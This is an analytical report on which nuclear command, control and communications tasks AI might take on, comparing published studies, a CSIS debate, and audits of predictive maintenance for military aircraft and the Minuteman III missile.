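# Which Nuclear Command and Control Tasks AI Could Safely Do, and Whether They Can Be Kept Separate

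## The functions of nuclear command and control and the kinds of AI that could serve them

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons by a head of state through an established chain of command. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used to exercise that authority. Launching weapons is a small part of the job. People also have to maintain missiles and aircraft, watch for an attack, prepare war plans and stay in contact with submarines. Computers have helped with this work since the 1950s, and advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have reopened the question of how much of it software should do. Many analysts accept AI in maintenance or message routing but regard it as dangerous in attack warning, targeting and launch. Judging that view requires some knowledge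 of the tasks and of what people mean by AI. Most of the public evidence on both is American.

### Authority and apparatus

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes NC2 as the ways and NC3 as the means. NC2 includes the president's authority to order a strike and the line of command along which the order passes. The radar, the relay aircraft and the officer on watch belong to NC3. The difference matters for AI because a government can change much of NC3 without changing who has the authority to order a strike. For example, the president might still have sole authority but be looking at a picture of events that software put together.

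Counts of the parts of the American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cited an estimate of 204 ground, space and airborne systems, and the 2026 edition cited 250. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) gives two figures, over 200 "programs of record" and over 250 "separate programs". Cortino and Murphy's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) counts over 250 "components". These sources count different units, so the higher figures do not necessarily mean that the network grew. According to Shanahan, the Air Force alone owns more than 100 of the systems, and even full descriptions of NC3 leave out a very large number of ordinary military networks and sensors that feed into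 it. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 through 2034.

The US military holds nuclear command and control to the always/never requirement that nuclear weapons must always work when properly ordered and must never be used otherwise. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls the "always" half positive control and the "never" half negative control. Strengthening one can weaken the other. Most American weapons carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with an authorised code. These locks make theft or a rogue launch much harder, but they also add a step that could fail when a president has given a lawful order. Warning sensors pose the same problem, because a radar that reports fainter tracks will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. AI that adds speed or sensitivity therefore has to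 meet both halves of the requirement.

### The five functions

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) listed the same five before the current interest in AI. The definitions below follow Shanahan and Cortino and Murphy, with one task added for each.

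| Function | Definition in US doctrine | One concrete task |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces and weapons | Reporting which bombers can fly today |
| Planning | Developing and modifying plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Choosing an aim point at which one weapon damages two targets |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, maintaining, assessing and sharing information on forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and world events | Checking a satellite's report of a launch against radar |
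| Decision-making | Assessing, reviewing and consulting when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons | Connecting the president with military commanders in a secure conference |
| Force direction | Implementing decisions on the execution, termination, destruction and disablement of nuclear weapons | Sending a coded order to a submarine |

Other official lists divide the work differently. One that Hays quotes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, makes detection, warning and attack characterisation a separate function. The older list puts them under "situation monitoring", along with the slow collection of intelligence about foreign arsenals. That grouping is awkward for deciding where AI belongs, because an analyst may have weeks to check a report on a new missile base, while a warning officer has minutes to check a launch.

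### One crisis through all five

A hypothetical crisis shows what each function passes to the next. The setting resembles a first-strike scenario in Hays, but the details are invented. Relations between Russia and NATO have collapsed, and Russian mobile missiles have left their garrisons.

At an American bomber base, mechanics find faults in two of twelve aircraft. The base reports ten ready to fly and two out of service until the next day. This readiness report, a product of force management, goes to the planners at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for nuclear operations.

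The planners now have targets with no aircraft assigned to them. To compare substitutes they use a calculation set out in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*:

probability of arrival = weapon system reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability to penetrate

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

Reliability comes from test data on each type of warhead and delivery system. Prelaunch survivability is the chance that the weapon survives an enemy strike, and the third term is its chance of getting past air defences. Suppose these values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and that a weapon which arrives has a 0.9 chance of doing the required damage. Damage expectancy is then about 0.58. If that is too low, planners can assign a second weapon from a different kind of platform. If it has the same odds and the two fail independently,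 the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 0.83. An error in the readiness report or the test data would carry through to these results. The planners then pass on a set of strike options, each with an estimate of what it would achieve.

When an infrared satellite registers heat that could be missiles lifting off, situation monitoring narrows to attack warning and assessment, which means detecting a possible missile attack from sensor data and judging within minutes whether it is real, how large it is and where it is aimed. The Department of Defense divides this work into four steps. In surveillance, sensors detect and report the event. In correlation, staff and computers combine the reports with one another and with intelligence. In warning, automated displays show the result while operators confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. In assessment, the commander of the North American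 Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian headquarters, judges whether an attack on North America is in progress. Two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, should support the judgement, so that one kind of fault cannot make both indicate a false attack. A missile from another continent leaves perhaps 15 to 30 minutes for everything, and one from a nearby submarine leaves less.

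The commander's assessment goes to the president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs over an emergency conference line. Decision-making begins at this point, though in practice conferences have been under way since the first ambiguous signal. The president hears the options that the planners prepared, along with their military, legal and diplomatic implications, and may consult allies if time allows. If he decides to strike, he chooses an option and proves his identity with codes from a card kept on him or nearby.

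Force direction turns that choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order. The Pentagon's command centre, working with STRATCOM, sends it by several routes at once. Submarines receive it at very low radio frequencies that penetrate seawater, so they don't have to surface. Crews compare the message with sealed codes already on board, and at least two people must confirm it and act. Once they do, the readiness report from the start is out of date, and force management must find out for the planners which aircraft, silos and submarines remain.

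A real crisis would be less orderly than this sequence. Cortino and Murphy expect the functions to blur together because leaders and operators will have little time and conflicting information. Planners may be rewriting options while the president is already on the line, and moving bombers to safety changes the survivability figure in their calculation.

### What "AI" can mean

In most disputes over AI in NC3, "AI" refers to several kinds of software. A single warning task, distinguishing the heat of a rising missile from that of a forest fire, is enough to show how they differ.

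Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote. For example, a program might raise an alert if a hot spot exceeds a certain brightness and climbs for a certain number of seconds. An engineer can read the rule and predict what it will do, including many of the cases it will get wrong. NC3 has depended on automation from the start. Hays traces this automation from the SAGE air-defence network of the 1950s, whose computers tracked aircraft from radar data, through the first missile-warning radars to 1970s satellites that detected missile plumes automatically.

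With machine learning, engineers supply recordings labelled "launch" or "fire", and the software adjusts its internal values until its answers fit the labels. Its behaviour comes from the data, so its designers do not fully specify it. It may detect launches that a written rule would miss. It may also fail without any obvious sign when conditions differ from those in the recordings, and nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack.

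Generative AI is machine learning that produces text, images or other content, including the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the same warning centre, it might write the duty officer a summary of what the sensors had found, but the summary could read fluently and still include something that was not in the sensor data.

An AI agent uses tools to carry out several steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. If told to find out what the hot spot is, it might request images from another satellite, search the records of past fires and draft a message to NORAD. A mistake in the first step would affect the later ones before anyone had checked it.

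These kinds of AI are less distinct than their definitions suggest. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, as deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) but also as using machine learning and improving with experience. A program that keeps learning will not keep giving the same answers. A trained model whose values engineers have frozen can be deterministic without anyone knowing how it will respond to a new input. For nuclear purposes, the more useful question is whether people can establish a program's behaviour in advance.

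Any of these kinds of software can run under tighter or looser human control. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. Under a looser arrangement, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, whether from overload, doubt or a broken communications link, the action is blocked under the first arrangement but goes ahead under the second. The looser arrangement may still be sensible for some work. Hays suggests that AI could reroute communications around jamming faster than any operator. Requiring approval for each change would lose that advantage. A person can approve an AI agent's goal and final product, but a system that needs approval for every step in between is not an agent.

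The value of human approval also depends on how carefully the person checks what they are approving. An officer with one minute and a single screen can meet the formal requirement without checking anything. US policy promises a human in the loop even for actions critical to "informing" a president's nuclear decision, but it is hard to say what approval would mean for a program that filters sensor data thousands of times a second.

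### What is publicly known of present use

In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, brought together 30 people from government, universities and policy institutes for an unclassified workshop. According to the workshop's report, participants broadly understood that AI was already part of NC2 and NC3, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Seven months later Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures. But he thought indirect integration, through adjacent systems, was "all but certain".

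Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "AI". The workshop report's example of present use is "classic" AI, rule-based software that fuses data from several command centres for early warning. The report says the United States is probably exploring machine learning, but that it is unclear whether generative AI is under consideration. Shanahan is referring to newer technologies like computer vision, large language models and agents. AI has been in NC3 for more than half a century if rule-based software counts, but it may have barely arrived if the term covers only software whose behaviour is learned.

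That resolves only part of the disagreement. A background paper printed with the workshop report says that AI, in discussions of NC3, generally means machine learning rather than rules written by people. It also says that the US military has for years used narrow AI tools for signals intelligence and early warning, both inside and outside NC3. Taken literally, these two statements mean that NC3 already uses machine learning, which contradicts Shanahan, but the paper names no system that would settle the question.

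Mishra and Reiner do name one: Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Relying on a 2021 press report, they present it as an example of machine learning. It is less clear whether Pathfinder is part of NC3. NORAD's commander gives the president the assessment of an attack, but a tool that builds a general picture of the skies could as easily count as adjacent to the nuclear system. Whether Shanahan's sentence holds therefore depends a good deal on what "directly" means.

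His claim about intentions looks too strong for the United States. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee that there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture". Hays quotes this passage, as do Mishra and Reiner. A sentence in a commander's annual statement is some evidence of intent, though weaker evidence than a funded programme would be.

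The most recent account suggests that the Pentagon is moving slowly to adopt AI in nuclear operations. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written on AI and nuclear stability since 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the department's adoption of AI, though some work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3. They said the department was focusing mainly on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. The heaviest use is therefore in conventional military work, which is similar in kind to two of the five nuclear functions, though not in how it is organised.

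Old equipment is one reason for the slow pace. Participants in the 2025 workshop said that much of the American system was not modern enough to run AI in operations soon. Hays notes that the directives for certifying NC3 systems are classified. Outsiders therefore cannot check which software has passed or what test a learned model would have to meet. The workshop's specialists were also working from very little public information about China.

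## Criteria for sorting the functions

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop knew of no US guidance or metrics for assessing a proposed use of AI in NC3. Analysts have devised their own tests, and eight criteria recur in the public literature. No single source lists all eight, and analysts usually apply several at once without saying which one decided a given case.

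### The eight criteria

The most obvious criterion is how bad an error would be and whether anyone could undo it. In *PONI Live Debate* (2025), the transcript of a debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Paul Scharre suggests asking how much can go wrong before a person has time to make an informed decision and intervene. If maintenance software wrongly rejects a working fuel pump, a squadron loses the pump and perhaps a day's flying, but missiles that a president launches because of a false report of an attack cannot be recalled.

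A person also needs enough time to check the output, and something to check it against. Workshop participants worried more about outputs meant to support a rapid decision than about those people can validate without time pressure. The same program can meet this criterion in one use and fail it in another. Planners have months to check a war plan that software drafts in peacetime, but only minutes if it rewrites an option while the president waits on the line.

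Another criterion is whether engineers have real examples of the task, collected under the conditions in which the system will operate, and an agreed measure of success. Scharre gives the example of an aircraft's autopilot. Taking off and landing are the same in war as in peace, so engineers can train and test the system on peacetime flights. For a nuclear attack, they would have to rely largely on simulation. *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), a literature review from the Future of Life Institute, notes that AI systems have often failed in the field even after training on real data.

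Analysts also distinguish software that informs by describing a situation, software that recommends by ranking the possible responses, and software that acts by changing something without waiting for approval. Jon Wolfsthal, director of the Global Risk Program at the Federation of American Scientists, shows how easily informing becomes recommending. A screen might display a green box reading "missile fueling identified" or a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Neither message proposes a response, but the red box pushes the reader towards one.

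A related criterion is the number of human decisions between an AI output and a launch. Engineers already use AI to help design computer chips, including chips for NC3, and Scharre does not object to that. People test and install the chips, and others judge the finished system's output, long before anyone considers a launch order. These intervening decisions protect against an error only if someone re-examines the output along the way, so an unchecked error in a readiness report can reach the strike calculation.

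Exposure to an adversary is an opponent's opportunity to tamper with a system's training data, inputs or code. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) argues that cutting a system off from outside networks does not remove this exposure. Its example is Stuxnet, malicious software that reached Iranian centrifuges although their control system had no outside connection. The paper recommends that NC3 operators assume an intruder is already inside.

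Another criterion is how a rival would interpret the system, since the rival cannot inspect it and may assume the worst. Wolfsthal imagines China combining large numbers of underwater drones with AI models of ocean temperature and sound to find American missile submarines. Beijing might regard this as ordinary anti-submarine work, but Washington would see a threat to its second-strike force, the weapons it counts on to survive an attack and retaliate. Wolfsthal doubts that any president would tell the US Navy to stop doing the same to Russian and Chinese submarines.

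The last criterion is whether a method without AI would work as well. The usual argument for AI in nuclear operations is that it would give leaders more time to decide. The workshop's participants pointed out that governments can gain time in other ways, some perhaps less risky. One option in the Future of Life Institute's review is to take weapons off launch-on-warning alert, in which a state prepares to fire before incoming warheads land. A president would then not have to decide before impact, and would have much less need for software that saves two minutes.

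### The published sortings compared

Analysts who apply these criteria get different results, partly because they are sorting different things. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study by the American research organisation CNA, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) asked whether AI would raise nuclear risk, lower it or have an uncertain effect. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a study for the think tank European Leadership Network, Saltini (2023) judged the danger by the model's type and degree of autonomy as well as its function. The Institute for Security and Technology published two of the studies compared here, the one by Wehsener and colleagues and the 2025 primer by Mishra and Reiner.

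| Source | Method | Basis of sorting | Lower concern or likely benefit | Higher concern or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | One-day unclassified workshop of 30 people, 27 February 2025 | Stakes, clear metrics, real data, human oversight | Maintenance and force management; early warning where rule-based software merges data | Planning, targeting, decision support and decision-making; more concern about communications and intelligence if generative AI is involved |
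| McDonnell and colleagues | Literature review, matrix of present uses, imagined forces of about 2035, two workshops | Effect on nuclear risk | Weapon safety and security, survivability of forces, more time for leaders, de-escalation | Uncertain: operations and maintenance; analysis, planning and decision support; performance of nuclear and non-nuclear forces; air and missile defence |
| Wehsener and colleagues | Literature review, roundtables, two workshops, tabletop exercise | Four activities: signal detection, decision support, target identification, implementation | "Areas of opportunity" include early warning, targeting data, planning and decision support | No ranking; warnings about tampering, opacity and uncritical reliance |
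| Saltini | Four commissioned bibliographies, two workshops, two tabletop exercises | Function, type of model, degree of autonomy | Choosing communication paths | Anything close to strategic decisions, above all with large opaque models |
| Mishra and Reiner | Primer for an April 2025 workshop, drawn from published sources | Technique, such as expert systems or computer vision | Predictable systems that people can verify | No ranking by function |

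All five studies rely on expert judgement. None measured how often a real system fails at a nuclear task, and none could have done so from public information. The studies also aren't independent of one another. The State Department's arms control bureau paid for the work of McDonnell and colleagues, Saltini, and Wehsener and colleagues. Philip Reiner co-wrote both of the Institute for Security and Technology's studies, and Wolfsthal's paper for the 2025 workshop reprints the list of opportunities from the earlier of the two. When several of these sources agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams working with separate evidence.

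### Where the sortings disagree

Workshop participants agreed that using AI for maintenance carried little risk and could make weapons safer. McDonnell and colleagues at CNA classed operations and maintenance as "uncertain", along with other uses that would make forces more capable. They argued that whether greater capability raises or lowers nuclear risk depends on who has it and for what purpose. A repair forecast that keeps more missiles ready might reassure the government that owns the missiles but alarm its rival. The workshop mostly considered what would happen if the software failed, while the CNA team also considered the effects of software that worked.

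The sources disagree more sharply about early warning. The workshop's report calls it one of the "low-stakes" uses, at least where "classic" AI merges several streams of data. The Future of Life Institute's review puts early warning and missile detection among the uses that governments might strictly regulate, one step below those they might prohibit. The workshop also concluded that AI is most dangerous where stakes are high, real data are scarce and human oversight is difficult. A false alarm of nuclear attack meets all three conditions, so the "low-stakes" label is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

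The most likely explanation is that participants were rating a kind of software, and the report applied the rating to the function it performs. Mishra and Reiner describe missile-warning systems in which rule-based software identifies a launch, calculates the trajectory and passes the result to human operators for validation. They add that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can predict and verify. Such software adds little new uncertainty to warning, but the stakes remain as high as ever. "Low added risk" would have been a better label than "low-stakes", but it would not apply to a learned model doing the same job.

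Scharre points out, however, that rule-based systems can become so complicated that their operators no longer understand them. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which conventional software behaved in ways that people had not predicted. Investigators could read the code afterwards and find the fault, which they often cannot do with a neural network. Finding the fault helps an airline prevent another accident, but it would be of little use after a nuclear launch.

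The sources disagree most about decision support. The workshop called it high-risk, Wehsener and colleagues listed it as an opportunity, and McDonnell and colleagues left it uncertain. One reason is that the term covers anything from a clearer map to a recommended strike. Another is that analysts do not know how leaders would treat the advice. They usually worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. But in the tabletop exercise run by Wehsener's team, players trusted human advisers more than machines and discounted what the AI told them. Many players in Saltini's exercises also preferred traditional systems, and some accepted the AI's advice mainly when it matched what they already believed. Younger players were more willing to trust it. The experts in these exercises did not face the fear or fatigue of a real crisis, so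 the results are weak evidence of what a president would do. They do suggest that analysts cannot simply assume leaders would trust AI too much or too little.

AI's effect on decision time is just as unsettled. McDonnell and colleagues list "decision-time compression" among the ways AI could raise nuclear risk and "decision-time expansion" among the ways it could lower it. Some workshop participants likewise said that faster analysis might give leaders more time to think or might encourage everyone to decide faster.

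Despite these arguments, all five of the nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) see particular value in AI for intelligence, early warning, decision support and resilient communications, according to Saltini. She draws on official statements and the views of outside experts, and for Russia almost entirely on the experts. Yet two of those uses, early warning and decision support, are the ones analysts dispute most.

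### The case for AI almost everywhere, and the case for none

Some people reject a middle position on which functions AI should perform. They would either allow it in nearly every nuclear command and control function and prohibit it only at the point of weapons employment, or keep it out entirely. The best-known public debate between these views took place at CSIS on 24 January 2025, on the motion that the United States should increase its reliance on AI to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025) covered it the same day.

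Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer who spoke in favour, argued that AI was appropriate across almost all of NC3, except for automated authority to release nuclear weapons "with humans not on the loop". A human "on the loop" only supervises, whereas US policy promises a human in the loop. Taken literally, her exception covers only automated release that no human supervises. She probably did not mean it so narrowly, because she also said in the debate that AI must never replace human judgement.

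Her first argument was that AI is already in use throughout NC3, from chip design to processing missile-warning data. Current use is hardly evidence of safety. Her main argument was that if machines sort the data and work out flight paths faster, people have more of the short warning time left to think. She also wanted AI to be used for modelling, war games and exercises.

Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that wrote its policy on autonomous weapons, replied that AI was nowhere near reliable enough for a mission with no tolerance for failure. An AI system might perform well for years in peacetime, win its operators' confidence and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. A person in the loop might not catch the failure. In 2003 the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft while under the nominal control of American crews who did not understand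 what the automation was doing.

Scharre anticipated the reply that AI will improve. Self-driving cars may already be safer than human drivers, he said, but engineers got them there by putting them on real roads, where they had accidents. Nuclear command offers no comparable way to test a system under real conditions, and the accidents would be unacceptable. This is a stronger argument than his claim, made in the same debate, that AI cannot adapt to novelty. That claim may weaken as models improve, but certifiers would still lack the real cases they need to show that a new model copes with a nuclear crisis. Scharre did say that a reliable way of seeing inside a neural network to learn why it gave an answer would change his view.

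Scharre opposed using AI for decisions on nuclear use and for the information that feeds them, but he accepted some other uses. These included chip design, autopilots, and computer vision for finding an adversary's mobile missile launchers. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University suggested that an automated alert might have prevented a 2007 incident in which the Air Force unknowingly flew six nuclear missiles across the country, and Scharre agreed that simple checks of that kind could help. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that he had argued against all uses of AI in nuclear command and control. His opening speech sounded like that, but the full transcript does not support it.

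Mineiro also accepted limits on AI. She did not want generative AI to work out responses to an attack, and she said AI became less appropriate the closer a task came to a decision to strike back. When the moderator, Heather Williams, asked whether one could always trace who was responsible for a mistake in information AI had supplied for a decision, Mineiro said no.

By the end, both speakers were separating acceptable uses of AI from unacceptable ones. They disagreed mainly about attack warning, but used different examples of it. Mineiro spoke of classifying objects and calculating flight paths after a launch, a task for which missile tests provide some real data. Scharre's example of a "terrible application" was a system that predicts a surprise attack before it happens, for which there are no data. A person could consistently accept the first use and reject the second.

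Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time remains in dispute. If software cuts the analysis of a possible launch from five minutes to two, but officers then need four minutes to decide whether they believe the result, the president loses a minute. Scharre raised this problem when he asked whether an algorithm's prediction would help policymakers or add noise to an already chaotic situation. Mineiro had no full answer and said that how people respond to such systems needed more funding and study.

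### Two uses on which the criteria conflict

The eight criteria are useful only if their answers can be combined, so the table below applies them to two uses that analysts often regard as reasonable. In one, software reroutes military messages around jamming without waiting for approval. In the other, computer vision searches satellite images in peacetime for a rival's mobile missile launchers and reports what it finds to analysts. The scores are illustrative and don't come from a published study.

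| Criterion | Rerouting messages around jamming | Finding a rival's mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Mixed: a lost order could be disastrous, but copies travel by other routes | Favourable: analysts can correct a false sighting |
| Time to check | Unfavourable: approval would remove the advantage of speed | Favourable: days or weeks |
| Real data | Mixed: plenty of ordinary traffic, little wartime jamming | Favourable: many real images |
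| Informs, recommends or acts | Unfavourable: acts | Favourable: informs |
| Steps from launch | Unfavourable: may carry the launch order itself | Favourable: several decisions away |
| Exposure to an adversary | Unfavourable: the jammer shapes the conditions | Unfavourable: the rival can use decoys and camouflage |
| A rival's reading | Favourable: does not threaten the rival's weapons | Unfavourable: threatens its second-strike force |
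| Method without AI | Mixed: duplicate routes already provide some protection | Mixed: people can search images, but more slowly |

The search for launchers has more favourable scores, five against one, but several analysts would rank the two uses in the opposite order. Saltini cites the choice of communication paths as a use in which a fault might do minimal harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a 2021 study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative found that improving communications was the use of AI most likely to make nuclear relations more stable. The search for mobile launchers, by contrast, is part of the American first strike that Russia has feared for decades and China more recently, which would destroy most of their weapons and leave missile defences to deal with the rest. Wolfsthal calls this a "splendid strike" and expects rapid AI-driven targeting to make it look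 more feasible.

The count is misleading for rerouting because it measures how close the software is to a launch, not what mistake the software could make there. A program that only chooses paths can delay or lose an order, but it cannot create one as long as it has no access to the codes that prove an order genuine. Its worst error would therefore violate the "always" half of the always/never requirement but not the "never" half. Whether that is tolerable depends on the weight given to each half. McDonnell and colleagues count a botched attempt to use nuclear weapons as a nuclear risk in its own right, so they could not dismiss such an error.

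Most of the criteria concern what would happen if the software were wrong, and by those criteria using AI to find mobile launchers looks fairly safe. The main danger arises when the software is right, because a rival that can no longer hide its missiles has a reason to launch them early in a crisis. More training data and better testing would raise the system's reliability score but make that danger worse. Scharre could fairly call this use sensible because the task has data and clear answers, while Wolfsthal could fairly worry about it because of what a rival would fear. Adding up the scores cannot settle their disagreement, because high accuracy does not offset the rival's fear and may well cause it.

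## Maintenance, logistics and communications

Maintenance and message routing are the two uses of AI that analysts most often call acceptable, but maintenance is easier for people to check. A mechanic can usually inspect a part that a maintenance program has marked as faulty, whereas nobody has time to review each routing choice while a launch order is being sent. Communications also includes judging whether a message is genuine, a task closely related to routing but much more dangerous to give to AI.

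### From a sensor reading to a repair

Armed forces can wait for a part to break before fixing it (reactive maintenance), replace it on a fixed schedule whatever its condition (preventive maintenance), or use data on its condition and history to estimate when it will fail (predictive maintenance). The fullest public account of the predictive method is *Military Readiness* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It gives the example of a tyre. A schedule might require a new one every 30,000 miles or three years, while a predictive system would use sensor readings and past records to pick a date shortly before the tyre was likely to fail. Predictive maintenance doesn't always require AI, but machine learning can help when the warning signs are spread across data from many sensors.

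A helicopter gearbox can illustrate how predictive maintenance works, though the numbers here are invented. Sensors record the gearbox's vibration and temperature in flight, and software combines these readings with its age, repair history and hours flown. A model trained on earlier gearboxes estimates a 20 percent chance of failure within the next 50 flying hours, compared with 1 percent for a healthy gearbox. That exceeds the threshold engineers have set, so the system prompts the squadron to open a work order. A mechanic takes off the cover and looks for metal chips or a cracked bearing. The squadron replaces the gearbox if it is damaged and otherwise returns it to service. Either way, the finding goes into the records, and engineers can use it to correct the model.

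Errors can enter at any stage. Army officials told GAO that pilots often round up the flight hours they log, which makes parts look more worn than they are. But a person examines the actual part, usually with days to do it, and catches most false alarms. The inspection also shows engineers clearly whether the prediction was right.

Missed faults are harder to catch because they don't prompt an inspection. The old preventive schedule guards against them. As long as mechanics still open the gearbox every few hundred hours, a fault that the software misses is no worse than it would have been without the software. But some of the savings come from lengthening the intervals between inspections. The Navy used predictive methods to adjust the intervals for main rotor gearboxes and other parts of its H-1 helicopters, and estimated that this avoided $100 million in costs over five years. One airline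 claims that more than 95 percent of its predictive prompts are valid, but that figure reflects only false alarms and leaves out failures for which the software gave no prompt.

### What the audits found

The Pentagon first told the services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that they were running pilot programmes and had some successes to report, but still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts.

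| Equipment | What the service reported |
|---|---|
| AH-64 Apache helicopter | Sensors found a gearbox fault that could have led to failure within a few hours |
| UH-60 Blackhawk helicopter | $215 million in costs avoided over six years |
| H-1 helicopters | An estimated 29 emergency landings avoided |
| F/A-18 fighters and related aircraft | About 80 percent fewer episodes of pilots impaired by poor oxygen supply, pressure loss or similar causes |
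| Amphibious assault vehicles | 32 percent less downtime and 6 percent higher availability after 18 months |
| Eight C-5 cargo aircraft | 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance and $1.2 million saved in under two years |
| Ten B-1 bombers | $5 million saved in two years |

These figures come from the services, which generally had no measures designed to test whether predictive maintenance worked. Army aviation officials said they could not demonstrate cause and effect. The C-5 saving works out at more than $14,000 per hour of unscheduled maintenance, so it presumably covers much more than labour. The Apache case is more convincing because the sensors found a specific fault in one gearbox.

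Measurement has improved only in places since then. By January 2026, GAO had closed nine of its 16 recommendations, but six of the seven still open concerned measuring or monitoring results. Two of those six were for the Air Force, which operates the country's bombers and land-based missiles. The Navy had produced metrics and a dashboard. None of the results in the table comes from a nuclear missile, and the B-1 no longer carries nuclear weapons. Navy guidance issued in 2022 requires predictive maintenance on ships and submarines where it is feasible and worthwhile, but allows exclusions for ballistic missile systems.

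GAO's most useful evidence on human checking comes from the destroyer USS Mason. When the Navy first tried predictive maintenance aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. After the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, they acted on the prompts more often. The crew's early scepticism, the opposite of automation bias, may have saved them unnecessary work, but it could just as easily have led them to ignore a correct warning.

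Accurate forecasts can also create shortages of spare parts. The Air Force chose components of its KC-135 refuelling aircraft for predictive maintenance partly because it had enough spares for them. After three years, those spares had run out. Squadrons that follow forecasts replace parts that still work, so demand can rise before the savings arrive. If that happened to a nuclear bomber in a crisis, a commander might know which parts were likely to fail but have no spares to replace them.

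### Missiles that stay in their silos

Failures are harder to predict in the Minuteman III, the American land-based nuclear missile, than in a helicopter. The Air Force keeps 400 of these missiles ready to launch. For most of the missile's history, it used a "fly-to fail" approach, which prioritised the number of missiles on alert over preventive maintenance. *Programmed Depot Maintenance*, an Air Force article by Young from about 2017, describes a change to planned overhauls on an eight-year cycle. The change also introduced a "predictive health measure", which scores the condition of each silo and launch control centre so that missile wings can decide where to send limited crews and parts.

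The records behind such scores are still scattered. In July 2026 the Air Force asked companies for an AI agent that could bring together data from about 60 disconnected systems, some of them local hard drives. Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to centralise the data failed. The agent would put design drawings, maintenance records and other material in one interface, starting with sensitive but unclassified information and perhaps later adding secret files. Under the request, the agent would have no role in launching or operating missiles.

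An agent like this mainly saves people from compiling data by hand, so its typical error would be a wrong summary. It might attribute one silo's repair history to another, or treat an outdated drawing as current. An engineer can catch such errors by opening the original records, but the Air Force wants the agent because doing that takes so long, and staff who no longer do it routinely will catch fewer mistakes.

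Other projects are further along. McCrea's *Minuteman III program embraces digital sustainment tool* describes an earlier contract for a data hub to display the health of the missile fleet. The software company Virtualitics has announced that the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center will use its prediction tool on the Minuteman III. This is evidence that the Air Force is buying such tools, but not that the tools work on missiles.

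The basic difficulty is that predictive tools have few missile failures to learn from. *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts* (McDonald, 2026) quotes an Air Force engine official as saying that the military typically used such tools on commercial-style engines, where it can benefit from commercial experience. The Minuteman has no civilian equivalent, and its rocket motors burn only once. According to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025), flight tests are a critical source of data on the missile's reliability and accuracy, but in 2020 the defence secretary allowed the Air Force to conduct fewer of them to save parts. Because the replacement missile, Sentinel, is delayed, the Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman until 2050 and test it until 2045.

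Even if 30 missiles in a row fly successfully, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A model could make better use of those 30 flights by relating the results to each missile's age and storage history, but it can't supply data on failures that nobody has observed. The danger is that a budget office will treat the model's forecasts as a substitute for flight tests, which are the main way to check the forecasts.

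### Warheads and the weapons laboratories

Test data are even scarcer for the warheads, because the United States has not exploded one since 1992. Its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, rely on simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, records of more than a thousand past tests, and a small number of warheads that technicians take apart each year. The laboratory directors give the secretaries of energy and defence an annual judgement on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume explosive testing.

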